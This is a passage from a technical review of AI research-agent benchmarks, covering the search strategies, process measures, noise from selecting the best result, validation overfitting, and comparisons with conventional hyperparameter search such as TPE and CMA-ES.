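| AdaptiveSearch | Starts greedy, then opens several branches when progress stalls | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Extends the best version in each of four stages and keeps a journal | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Keeps one version and accepts only improvements | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Improves the best version in a tree and sometimes repairs a failed one | 0.178 | 49.4% |
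| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations of programs and exchanges the best ones | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Writes a batch of ideas at the start and tests each separately | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Uses Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising versions against little-explored ones | 0.132 | 28.4% |

An agent's win rate is the share of its task-by-task comparisons with the other agents that it wins. The researchers built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, after seeing how the other six performed.

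Autoresearch, the simplest strategy, and The AI Scientist v2, one of the most elaborate, are practically tied. Their averages differ by 0.001, which is well within the noise, since the published spread between rounds implies a standard error of about 0.010 for autoresearch and 0.013 for The AI Scientist v2. AIDE is only 0.014 behind autoresearch, which is also within the noise, so it is hard to agree with Zou and colleagues that autoresearch and The AI Scientist v2 are "well above" the rest.

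The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the task about hiding which photographs a network trained on, three agents gained between 0.48 and 0.58 and the other three gained almost nothing. Without this task, the gap between the best and worst averages among the original six agents shrinks from 0.061 to 0.037.

Three other tasks have no worst possible score, so the researchers divide by the baseline score instead. One of these asks the agent to make a language model forget facts about invented authors. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.944 on it, which accounts for more than a quarter of its overall mean. But the baseline is so bad that a model with this score is still far from having forgotten the facts. The test that compares it with a model that never saw them gives a p-value of about one in two billion. Without the three tasks, the leaders are still nearly tied, averaging about 0.16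 each.

### When does greedy search do well?

Zou and colleagues propose an explanation for the tie. A greedy agent can collect improvements one after another when they are common. When improvements are rare, it gets stuck because it rejects every change that does not help immediately, while an agent with several branches has a better chance of making further progress.

To test this, they measured each task's opportunity density,

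φ = Σ improvement / Σ (d / d_max),

where d is how far a version's code is from the starting code and d_max is the largest such distance in the run. Both sums include only the steps that beat the baseline. They calculated φ for each run, averaged it by task and split the tasks at the median. Autoresearch came first of the seven agents on the nine high-density tasks, with 0.349, and sixth on the nine low-density tasks, with 0.035.

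The ranking does reverse, but φ measures the average size of an improvement relative to the distance travelled, not how common improvements are. Suppose that on one task only two steps out of 100 beat the baseline, by 0.30 each, at a relative distance of 0.6. Then φ = 0.60 / 1.2 = 0.5. On another task, 90 steps beat it by 0.03 each at the same distance, so φ = 2.7 / 54 = 0.05. The second task has 45 times as many improving steps but a tenth of the density, because the number of improving steps cancels out of φ.

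The real tasks show the same mismatch. Recognising objects in unfamiliar visual styles counts as a low-density task, but all six original agents improved on the baseline on average. The gains were small because the baseline was already 86% accurate. Training a network under a strict privacy limit counts as a high-density task, but three of the six agents never beat the baseline in the held-out test.

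Autoresearch also kept improving on the low-density tasks. It first beat the baseline after 10.7 steps on average, compared with 7.7 on the high-density tasks, and reached its best validation score at step 88 on average. Many of its late improvements may have been too small to matter or helped only on the validation data. On the low-density tasks, the average gap between its validation and test improvements was 0.023, which was the largest among the six agents and about two thirds of its test improvement.

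The split shows that greedy search did well where large gains were available. The researchers could use their existing logs to test the explanation about rare improvements, by calculating the proportion of steps that improved on the best version so far.

### The agent that switches

AdaptiveSearch begins exactly like autoresearch, but it permanently switches strategy when its best validation score has risen by no more than 0.025 on the normalized scale over the last 50 steps. It then works on up to three branches in turn, each starting from one of the best versions found so far. Each branch's first idea must use a different mechanism.

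AdaptiveSearch ranked second on the high-density tasks and first on the low-density ones, and it had the highest overall mean, 0.208. It led The AI Scientist v2 by 0.015, which is about one standard error of the difference, assuming AdaptiveSearch's results varied as much as the others'. The researchers also designed it after studying results on the same 18 tasks, so it needs a test on new ones.

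The switching rule may not reliably detect when an agent has stalled. In the unfamiliar-styles task, none of the original six agents gained more than 0.015 in any round, so a rule that switches unless the gain exceeds 0.025 would almost certainly trigger at the first opportunity, after step 51, even if the agent was still improving. Flat stretches are also normal. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected progress curves from 13 public sources of agent runs and describes them as staircases with long flat stretches and rare jumps.

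After the switch, AdaptiveSearch not only branches but also monitors how its code is changing, and prompts the model to try deeper changes or return to a direction that worked. One of its thresholds depends on the farthest distance any agent reached on that task in the 324 earlier runs, so it used information that the other agents lacked. Testing one version that always switches after step 51, and another that gives the model the same prompts without branching, would show which part helped.

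### What the shared editor leaves out

Giving every agent the same editor makes the comparison fairer but the agents less realistic. *FML-bench* removed each agent's own editor, literature search, image analysis of plots, and repeated runs with different seeds. Autoresearch changed the most, because Karpathy's original uses a coding agent that can inspect files and run commands. The *FML-bench* version is a fixed program that calls a model for ideas and passes them to an editor, which cannot run the code it writes.

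Such tools can matter more than the strategy. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this on MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle data-science competitions. In one setup, the model wrote a complete program from a description of the data and could revise it only after a crash. In the other, it worked as a coding agent that could explore the data, run code and debug. The second setup produced by far the largest improvement in the study.

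The coding agent then had 24 hours under four search rules: always continue from the latest version, continue from the best, balance good versions against rarely tried ones, or start afresh each time. No rule was significantly better than another. The largest difference was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard (95% interval −1.4 to 6.6), so a moderate effect is still possible.

A single 24-hour session, in which the agent decided for itself what to try next, won medals significantly more often than any of the four. An agent like this does much of its searching within what would be one step in *FML-bench*. It can test an idea on a small sample, drop it and try another before running the official validation. The ranking of strategies in *FML-bench* therefore applies best to agents whose model only suggests edits.

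An earlier study, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, varied both the search policy and the operations an agent could use to change a program. It found that their combination was critical, so the two cannot be judged entirely separately. According to *ScienceFlow*'s (2026) summary of that study, more advanced search brought only marginal benefits with AIDE's set of operations.

### Twelve ways to describe a run

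Zou and colleagues also measured how each run unfolded. Four of their twelve measures use a program called GraphCodeBERT, which converts each version of the code into a vector (a list of numbers). Programs with a similar structure should have vectors that are close together. The last column below gives each measure's rank correlation with final test improvement over all the runs. The correlation is +1 if the measure and the improvement put the runs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

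| Measure | What it records | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration spread | Average distance of the versions from their midpoint | +0.094 |
| Exploration uniqueness | Clusters of similar versions, divided by valid steps | +0.012 |
| Exploration reach | Greatest distance of any version from the starting code | +0.115* |
| Effective dimension | How many directions the versions spread out in | −0.140* |
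| Validation–test gap | Difference between validation and test improvement | +0.097 |
| Valid step ratio | Share of steps with a valid result | +0.086 |
| Area under the best-so-far curve | Best validation improvement so far, averaged over all steps | +0.784* |
| First-improvement step | When the agent first beat the baseline | −0.291* |
| Late-gain fraction | Share of the validation gain made in the second half | −0.042 |
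| Best-improvement step | When the agent first reached its best validation score | +0.104 |
| Token cost | All text the model read and wrote | −0.005 |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | −0.094 |

If e₀ is the vector for the starting code and e_t the vector for the version at step t, then

reach = max ‖e_t − e₀‖.

For effective dimension, let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the vectors along their principal directions. Then

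effective dimension = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

With variances of 9 and 1, this gives 10² / 82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the movement is along one line. With variances of 5 and 5, it gives 10² / 50 = 2.

Both measures may partly reflect code length. GraphCodeBERT reads a long program in fixed-length chunks, and the researchers add up the chunks' vectors. Adding enough code to fill another chunk can therefore move the program's vector a long way, even if the new code does little. An agent that mainly makes its program longer could have a large reach and a low effective dimension, a combination the researchers call "far-and-focused" and observed in The AI Scientist v2 and autoresearch.

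The other two formulas need only the log. If n of T steps returned a valid result,

valid step ratio = n / T,

and if P_t is the best validation improvement up to step t,

area under the curve = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_T) / T.

Here is an invented run of ten steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 0 | 0.04 | crash | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.07 | crash | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
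| Best so far | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.78, so the area under the curve is 0.078. Eight of the ten steps are valid, so the valid-step ratio is 0.8. The first improvement comes at step 2 and the best at step 8. Halfway through, the agent has gained 0.10 of its final 0.12, so the late-gain fraction is 0.02 / 0.12, or about 17%. An agent that reached 0.12 at step 2 and never improved again would have an area of 0.108, while one that reached it only at step 10 would have an area of 0.012.

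### Does early progress predict the final score?

Zou and colleagues conclude that early improvement and focused exploration are associated with good final results, while diversity and cost are not. Much of the +0.784 correlation for the area under the curve comes from how that measure is defined, so it is weaker evidence about early improvement than it appears.

The area is an average of best-so-far scores, so it cannot exceed the final validation improvement. It also depends on how much improvement the task allows. A run that can gain at most 0.015 cannot have an area above 0.015, even if it makes the whole gain at step 1. A run on the forgetting task that gains nothing until step 90 and then jumps to 0.9 has an area of 0.099. The slow run ranks higher on both measures only because its task allows larger gains. The researchers acknowledge the overlap between the measures and argue that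 the correlation is too large for the overlap alone to explain, but they don't calculate how much correlation the overlap would produce.

Dividing the area by the final validation improvement would separate speed from size. For the invented run, this gives 0.078 / 0.12 = 0.65. If runs with a higher ratio also had better test scores than other runs on the same task, early progress would really be informative. Another option comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which rescales the area separately for each dataset:

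rescaled area = (area − area of random search) / (area of best statistical method − area of random search).

Random search then scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, so an easy dataset no longer raises every agent's result.

Task differences could also explain the correlation of −0.291 for the first-improvement step, since some tasks may allow gains that are both early and large. The correlation was −0.437 on the nine high-density tasks and +0.017 on the other nine. For autoresearch alone it was −0.024. An early first improvement is therefore not a general sign that a run will finish well.

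The evidence for reach and effective dimension is weaker still. Reach accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of runs, and effective dimension for about 2%. Neither correlation would remain significant after the usual correction for testing twelve measures, which requires p below about 0.004, and neither is significant within either half of the tasks.

The p-values are also too low because they treat the 324 runs as independent. The 18 runs on each task share the same data, starting code and room for improvement. If all runs on a task turned out alike, the study would have only 18 independent observations, and a correlation would need to be about 0.47 in either direction to be significant. Only the area under the curve would reach that threshold. The effective number of independent observations is somewhere between 18 and 324. A better analysis would rank the runs within each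 task and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

The same caution applies to the measures with no significant correlation. The uniqueness measure is based on only about three to seven clusters in a typical run, so it could easily miss differences between ideas. Neither uniqueness nor the effective proposal count in the Carnegie Mellon controls provides evidence that variety alone improves the score. But *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its results on MLE-bench. The effect of diversity may depend on the agents, the tasks and how researchers count ideas.

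### Measures that matter without predicting the score

Someone running an agent may still need a measure that does not predict the final score. Of the original six agents, The AI Scientist v2 had the lowest valid step ratio, 0.73, and AIDE the highest, 0.89, which is about 27 failed steps per run against 11. The AI Scientist v2 still finished ahead, but on an expensive cluster the failures could decide which agent is worth using. Among runs of 100 steps, token use did not correlate with the final score, but this doesn't show what an agent would gain from a larger budget.

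Other measures cover qualities that researchers value for their own sake. *Heuresis* (2026) compares six search strategies by the quality, diversity and novelty of their ideas. When two agents have the same score, someone who wants several different starting points for future work may reasonably prefer the agent with more varied ideas.

A process measure should tell the reader something new. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), which studies agents that write software tests, argues that earlier work showed that process scores can disagree with final results, but not how useful that disagreement is once the outcome and cost are known. By this standard, the area under the curve adds little unless it is separated from the final score. The valid step ratio adds more, because the final score does not show how many steps failed.

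### Process measures with newer models

All 324 main runs used GPT-5.4. In a smaller comparison, Zou and colleagues kept the autoresearch strategy and changed only the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best final results, GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 reached its best results earliest. The researchers did not compare strategies using Gemini or Claude, so the ranking might be different with those models.

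In a later benchmark, changing the underlying model did change the agents' ranking. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six research harnesses up to 100 experiments on each of nine goals, such as the smallest language model or the shortest training time, while keeping the trained model's bits per byte below 1.05. Each harness ran with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A simple loop that changed one program at a time came second with both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. AutoScientists, a team of agents, came first with Opus 5 and fifth with Astra. It ran an average of 85 experiments with Opus 5 and only 30 with Astra, which probably explains part of the drop. The published table has one result per harness and goal, so luck could also have changed the order.

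The same benchmark shows what a final score can hide. With Claude Opus 5, four harnesses reduced training time to 270 seconds, but they first reached that time after 12, 39, 50 and 99 experiments. The benchmark checks the time only every 30 seconds, so the four programs may not be equally fast, but the eightfold difference in the number of experiments still matters to someone paying for them.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 36 long tasks, running each model three times on each task. It calculated three process scores from the logs without using a model as a judge. Solution framing rewards reaching a high score early, execution rewards changes that run correctly, and feedback control rewards keeping good results and recovering from bad changes. Solution framing is calculated from the best-so-far curve, so it overlaps with the final result, as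 the area under the curve does.

The other two scores are more informative. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final results (0.663 and 0.652) and the same score for solution framing, but GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini scored higher on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858).

Gemini's advantage in feedback control needs careful interpretation, though, because it submitted an average of only 2.5 rounds for evaluation, compared with 10.1 for GPT-5.5, and so had far fewer chances to make its solution worse. When it did, it recovered less well, earning 32% of the available recovery credit compared with 61% for GPT-5.5. For a run with no setbacks, the feedback score measures only how much of the best result the agent kept. Li and colleagues point this out and publish the number of rounds, because without that number a cautious agent would look like one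 that recovers well.

They also ran some models in a different harness. Moving Kimi K2.7 Code from the shared harness to its own raised its average score over three runs by 0.055, while the best score of the three changed little whichever harness was used. Comparing only the best runs would have missed most of this effect on reliability.

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) uses measures meant to diagnose specific abilities in agents that read financial reports and develop trading signals. Among other things, it records how often an agent resubmits unchanged code after a failed check, whether it loses track of its goal when the harness shortens its history, and how much of its performance disappears in a later test period. Each measure can identify a problem that a developer could try to fix, even if it doesn't correlate with the final score across hundreds of runs.

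## Testing score gains against noise and conventional search

Benchmarks rank agents by their scores, and every score includes some luck. Training the same recipe twice usually gives two different results because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A loop that keeps its best result will often keep a lucky one, so evaluators need to estimate how much of a gain chance could produce. It also helps to check whether an ordinary search program, with no language model, would have found the same gain.

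### The best of 200 equal trials

Suppose an agent runs 200 valid trials and none of its changes has any effect. Every version has a true score of 0.9800 bits per byte, and randomness in training makes the measured scores vary around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ = 0.0010. The average of the 200 scores will be very close to 0.9800, but the loop reports the lowest one. On average, the best of N such scores beats the true score by κ_N · σ, where

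κ_N = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from it falls below z.

| Number of equal trials | 4 | 16 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected luck of the best one, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.24 |

With 200 trials, the expected best score is about 0.9773, an apparent gain of 0.0027 from changes that did nothing. Trial t is compared with the starting recipe and t − 1 earlier trials, so it has a 1 in t + 1 chance of being the best so far. Over 200 trials these chances add up to 4.9, so the loop would also record about five keeps. The NanoChat search had five keeps in 200 trials too, so the number of keeps could not have shown that its gains were real, but they were far too large to be luck.

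In real searches some changes do help, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how large that part is. If the true effects of a batch of changes have standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

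Half of the lead is real when the ideas vary as much as the noise does, but only a tenth is real when they vary a third as much. The ideas left late in a run often differ very little, so changes kept late deserve less trust than those kept early.

A keep-if-better rule can even accept harmful changes. A change that makes the true score worse by exactly e still looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the log records an average gain of about half of e.

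A lucky score also blocks later improvements. In the example above, the loop would compare every new recipe with 0.9773, so it would usually discard a recipe with a true score of 0.9785, even though that recipe is actually better than the current one.

### Repeating the winner

Different repetitions remove different kinds of luck:

| Source of luck | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Random seeds used in training | Retrain the winner and the starting recipe with new seeds |
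| The particular validation examples | Score the winner once on examples that played no part in the search |
| The path that the search happened to take | Repeat the whole search |

The easiest check is a confirmation run, which retrains the winner once with a new seed. In the invented example, the retrained winner would score 0.9800 on average, and the gain would disappear. A held-out test also works because nobody chose the winner for being lucky on those examples. It stops working if the experimenter tests several candidates on it and reports the best.

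A single confirmation run is still noisy. If the experimenter trains both recipes k times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). For a gain of size δ to be twice its standard error,

k = 8 (σ/δ)².

Detecting a gain as large as σ, the standard deviation of scores between runs, takes eight runs of each recipe, and detecting a gain half as large takes 32. In autoresearch, the 16 runs for the larger gain would take 80 minutes.

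Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built such repeats into their system. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tuned the training of small neural networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. In a docking task, the configuration with the best single run scored 0.33 (lower is better). With ten new seeds it averaged 0.61, while another configuration averaged 0.38. Because of the repeats, the researchers chose the second configuration over the one they would otherwise have published.

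The system accepts a gain only if it is at least twice the standard deviation of a reference configuration's scores. In a simpler rendezvous task, the reference missed its target by 4.04 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres across ten seeds. The final configuration missed by 0.101 metres, a gain of about 15 standard deviations, which is far too large to attribute to variation between seeds.

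The reference varies too much to be a good standard for judging the later steps, though. Its standard deviation of 0.26 metres is larger than the final configuration's entire error, so no late improvement could count by that standard. The final configuration varied by only 0.007 metres. Researchers who want to judge changes kept late in the search need to measure the noise again near the end.

Confirmation also loses its value when the loop accepts too small a gain. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that adopted any change with a gain above zero on a separate confirmation set. In one run it adopted a change that flipped seven answers one way and six the other, the smallest net difference possible with 13 changed answers. However, Hu and Tang found no benefit over whole runs from making the adoption rule stricter. For example, runs that chose a candidate on half of the questions and confirmed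 it on the other half ended 1.6 points below runs that simply kept any change that scored better, with a standard error of 1.2. A confirmation set is therefore a dependable way to report a gain, but it may not help the agent search.

Comparing two agents requires repeating the whole search. *Rehearse* ran its own method and a plain loop five times each on a forecasting task. The plain loop reduced the error by between 31.1% and 59.9%. The paper's method reduced it more on average (54.0% against 40.1%) and in four of the five pairs of runs, but someone who had run only the second pair would have concluded that the plain loop was better.

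### What happens when an agent reuses a validation set

New seeds cannot reveal whether a recipe suits the validation examples unusually well, because every trial uses the same examples. Statisticians have a bound for the simple case. Suppose the validation set has n examples, the loss on each lies between 0 and 1, and someone fixes N models before looking at any scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the N validation scores differs from the model's true score by more than

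√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n ).

Because N is inside a logarithm, testing many models that were fixed in advance raises the error bound only slightly. An agent, however, chooses each model after seeing earlier scores. Different scores would have led it to different models, so N has to count every model it could have reached.

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed the theory of this adaptive reuse, showing that a holdout stays reliable if the answers reveal only limited information about it. That year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt applied the idea to competition leaderboards with the Ladder, which releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the previous best. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version on research agents, in which the agent learns after each trial only whether it improved on the best so far.

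The table shows what the bound guarantees for 50 trials, 5,000 validation images and 95% confidence. Bertran and colleagues report the 4.7-point value, and the other values follow from the formula.

| What the agent learns | Models to count | Largest gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 models are fixed | 50 | 2.8 |
| Improved or not, stopping after seven improvements | 14 million | 4.7 |
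| Improved or not, with no limit on improvements | 2⁵⁰ | 6.2 |
| The exact accuracy each time | 5,001⁵⁰ | 20.7 |

These are worst-case guarantees, not forecasts. An agent that reads exact scores could overfit by 20 points without violating the bound, but overfitting that much would almost require a deliberate attempt. The bound also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, so it does not apply directly to bits per byte, which a single very surprising token can increase without limit.

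### Measured gaps between validation and test

Bertran and colleagues found much smaller gaps in practice. They ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. On the five classification tasks, the one-bit agents' validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well on held-out data as agents that saw exact scores, so the exact scores apparently added little useful information.

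Their explanation is that good training recipes are short. They condensed each agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens and gave it to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent matched the original to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short has little room for quirks of the validation data. The gaps between validation and held-out results grew only when the researchers gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise accuracy "at all costs". In that setting, the validation result was more than 10% better at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

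Hu and Tang found much larger gaps without such encouragement. Their small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions, compared with 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

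Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the size of the validation sets. At a true accuracy of 70%, a score based on 16 questions has a standard error of 11.5 points, and one based on 5,000 has a standard error of 0.6. Selecting the best of many noisy scores then inflates the measured gain. When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 validation questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

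Hu and Tang also tested a correction that used about a tenth of the resources of the search. They scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by nearly 6 points. An audit set of 64 questions is therefore large enough to expose a fictitious gain of 15 points, but too small to confirm a real gain of three.

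Agents often write their own validation code, which creates another problem in longer runs. On MLE-bench, a collection of Kaggle competitions, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* found that choosing the final submission by its hidden test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Researchers took this as a sign of overfitting. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected noise in the scoring. They split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. They hid the labels of the two 10% parts from the agents and did all scoring in a separate environment.

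With this setup, the average position on the human leaderboard rose from the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 76.0th after 72. When agents scored themselves, it stayed near the 56th or 57th. Choosing the final submission on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. If the agents had overfitted to the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have worked clearly better. Unreliable scoring therefore explains the earlier losses better than overfitting does. Hambardzumyan and colleagues changed the splits, the secrecy and the scoring code together, so it is unclear which change helped most.

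This result complicates a recommendation in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) against using the same score to guide a search and to validate its outcome. Separate data are still safer, but they help little if the agent can change how the score works between trials.

In more recent runs, the size of the gap varied with how the agent worked. Brilliantov and colleagues compared the submission that agents chose by validation score with the one that had the best test score. The difference was 6.8 percentile points when agents made many independent attempts and 1.9 when one agent worked in a single long session. The gap was probably smaller in the single session because the agent reused the same validation code throughout.

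Even a perfect selection rule could not close these gaps completely, because the submission with the best test score is the best of many noisy results and owes part of its lead to luck.

### Conventional search on autoresearch

Soon after Karpathy released autoresearch, critics said it had rediscovered part of AutoML, according to Fortune. AutoML is an older field that automates the choice of models and settings. Ferreira and colleagues tested how much the language model added. They ran nine methods on the autoresearch task, giving each 24 hours of training on one GPU and repeating each search with three seeds.

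Four of the methods use no language model:

- **Random search** draws every setting at random and ignores earlier results.
- **TPE** (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into good and bad ones, and tries settings that are much more common among the good ones.
- **CMA-ES** draws settings from a normal distribution, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that worked.
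- **SMAC** uses decision trees to predict the score of untried settings.

These methods could change only the 14 hyperparameters, within ranges that people had set. One language-model agent had the same restriction, while another could rewrite the whole training script. Two versions of a method called LLAMBO used a language model to predict scores within a conventional search. The ninth method, Centaur, is a hybrid in which CMA-ES makes a proposal for every trial. In 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal and the state of the search, and may replace the proposal with its own.

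| Method | Best bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editing, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editing, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
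| Code editing, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, version from the original paper | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| 14 settings only, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code editing, even with Opus, still falls short of TPE, the best conventional method, but their results do not support ranking the two. A language model free to rewrite the program did about as well as TPE, which adjusted 14 numbers. TPE leads by 0.0002, and the standard error of the difference is 0.0019, almost ten times as large. By the formula for repeats, confirming a gap of that size would take more than a thousand 24-hour searches with each method.

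Centaur's lead is more plausible but also uncertain. With Opus, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is not significant with only three runs of each. The share of trials that use the language model may matter as much as the model's quality. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it was used in 10% of trials, nearly matching Opus at 30%. That was the best result among the five shares the researchers tried, and it comes from two runs, so it probably includes some luck too.

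The large differences are reliable. TPE beat random search by 0.0105, more than six standard errors. The agent restricted to the 14 settings barely improved on the starting score of about 0.991. A report on an agent that only adjusts settings should therefore compare the agent with TPE or a similar method, because random search is much easier to beat.

### Running out of memory as a sign of learning

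A trial runs out of memory when its model or batch is too large for the GPU. Since the limit never changes, a method that learns from failure should exceed it less often as the search goes on. Random search, which doesn't learn from earlier trials, failed in 56% of trials, compared with 11% for TPE and 16% for CMA-ES. The LLAMBO version from the original paper failed in 48%, although its language model was given the failed trials.

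A method can also have a low failure rate because it takes no risks. The agent restricted to 14 settings failed in only 1% of trials, but it stayed close to a starting recipe that already fitted in memory, and its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh as long as TPE's. A method's failure rate is therefore informative only alongside how far its settings move between trials. Comparing the early and late parts of a run would test learning more directly.

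Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than varied proposals, but the failures themselves took little time. A trial that ran out of memory ended within 30 seconds, while a valid one took five minutes. Random search made 568 trials per run, so its failures used at most about two and a half of the 24 hours. It still completed roughly 250 valid trials, compared with about 280 for TPE, and a difference of 30 trials can hardly explain TPE's large lead. More likely, random search did worse because it cannot learn from earlier trials which learning rates work, just as it cannot learn where the memory limit lies.

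It matters whether the budget is set in hours or in trials. If every method had 300 trials instead of 24 hours, random search would have only about 130 valid results, and a failed trial would use as much of the budget as a successful one.

The score assigned to a failed trial can also affect a search. Ferreira and colleagues gave every memory failure a score of 100, when valid scores were close to 1. TPE and CMA-ES use only the order of the scores, so a penalty of 2 would have had the same effect. A method that predicts the score itself may be more sensitive to the penalty, because the difference between 1 and 100 can make the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 negligible. If failures are left out altogether, the method can keep returning to settings that do not fit in memory. The Optuna version of LLAMBO excludes failed trials from the data used to predict scores, so its 61% failure rate is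 weak evidence that language models ignore failures.

### What a 24-hour budget leaves out

Ferreira and colleagues counted training time but not the time the language models spent writing proposals. This is reasonable for comparing proposal quality, but it favours the language models in a practical comparison. TPE needs almost no time to choose the next settings, whereas the code-editing agent writes out the complete training script for every trial. If each answer took a minute, the Opus agent's roughly 300 trials would take five extra hours, enough for TPE to run another 60 trials. With the smaller Qwen model, code editing needed about four times as much training time as the conventional methods to reach a similar score, even without counting the time for answers.

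The budget also omits human work. Someone had to choose a range for each of the 14 settings before the conventional methods could start, and sensible ranges rule out many bad experiments. The code-editing agent needed no ranges. A complete account would list each method's training time, language model cost, total elapsed time and human preparation.

Like the version of autoresearch in *FML-bench*, the code-editing agent could not run commands or test its code, so an ordinary coding agent might have scored better.

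### Where agents do better than conventional search

Autoresearch begins with an untuned recipe, which leaves easy gains for any method that adjusts settings. *Automating ML for Science* started from 20 published baselines, ten of which the original researchers had already tuned. One version of its agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, could use only random search and TPE on the existing settings. With the same computing budget as the unrestricted agent, it gained far less on every benchmark. This comparison is a good model for other studies because the same agent ran both versions, so the difference comes from the freedom to change the architecture, the training objective and other parts of the program.

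*ATTUNE* (2026), from Amazon, reports another win for an agent. The agent speeds up the training of large models and can change any option in the training software, though separate code rejects changes known to alter the training itself. With equal GPU-hours, it beat random search and Bayesian optimization (the family of methods that includes TPE). The agent has an advantage because it can diagnose a slow run and has prior information about what many of the options do, while a conventional method has to infer their effects from scores alone.

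Comparisons of conventional search with small or old models provide little evidence about current agents. On the 30 tasks of *AgentHPOBench* (2026), random search scored 0.325 and TPE 0.298, well ahead of Gemma2-2B (0.089) and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.112). The difference between random search and TPE was within the noise. The benchmark allows only a few trials, which probably leaves TPE too little data to learn from. Random search can be an adequate baseline under such a budget, although it was a weak one on autoresearch.

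*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study on autoresearch, also found that hybrids do well. In its system, a language model writes new versions of the program and a statistical model predicts which are worth running. From the same starting point, this reduced bits per byte 2.4 times as much as a language model working alone. The system can write and revise several candidates for each one it trains, so running the same number of experiments does not mean using the same amount of computing.

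The strongest models in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison date from early 2026, and newer ones could well change the order of TPE and code editing. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) tested later models, but on a different problem. Its agents designed new optimization algorithms, which the researchers compared with CMA-ES on eight simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5's algorithm matched or beat CMA-ES on six. DeepSeek V4 Flash's algorithm had the highest average on one task, but its lead over CMA-ES was smaller than its own standard error. Tests of newer models still need repeated runs and a conventional baseline.

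### A random-search arm and failure predictions

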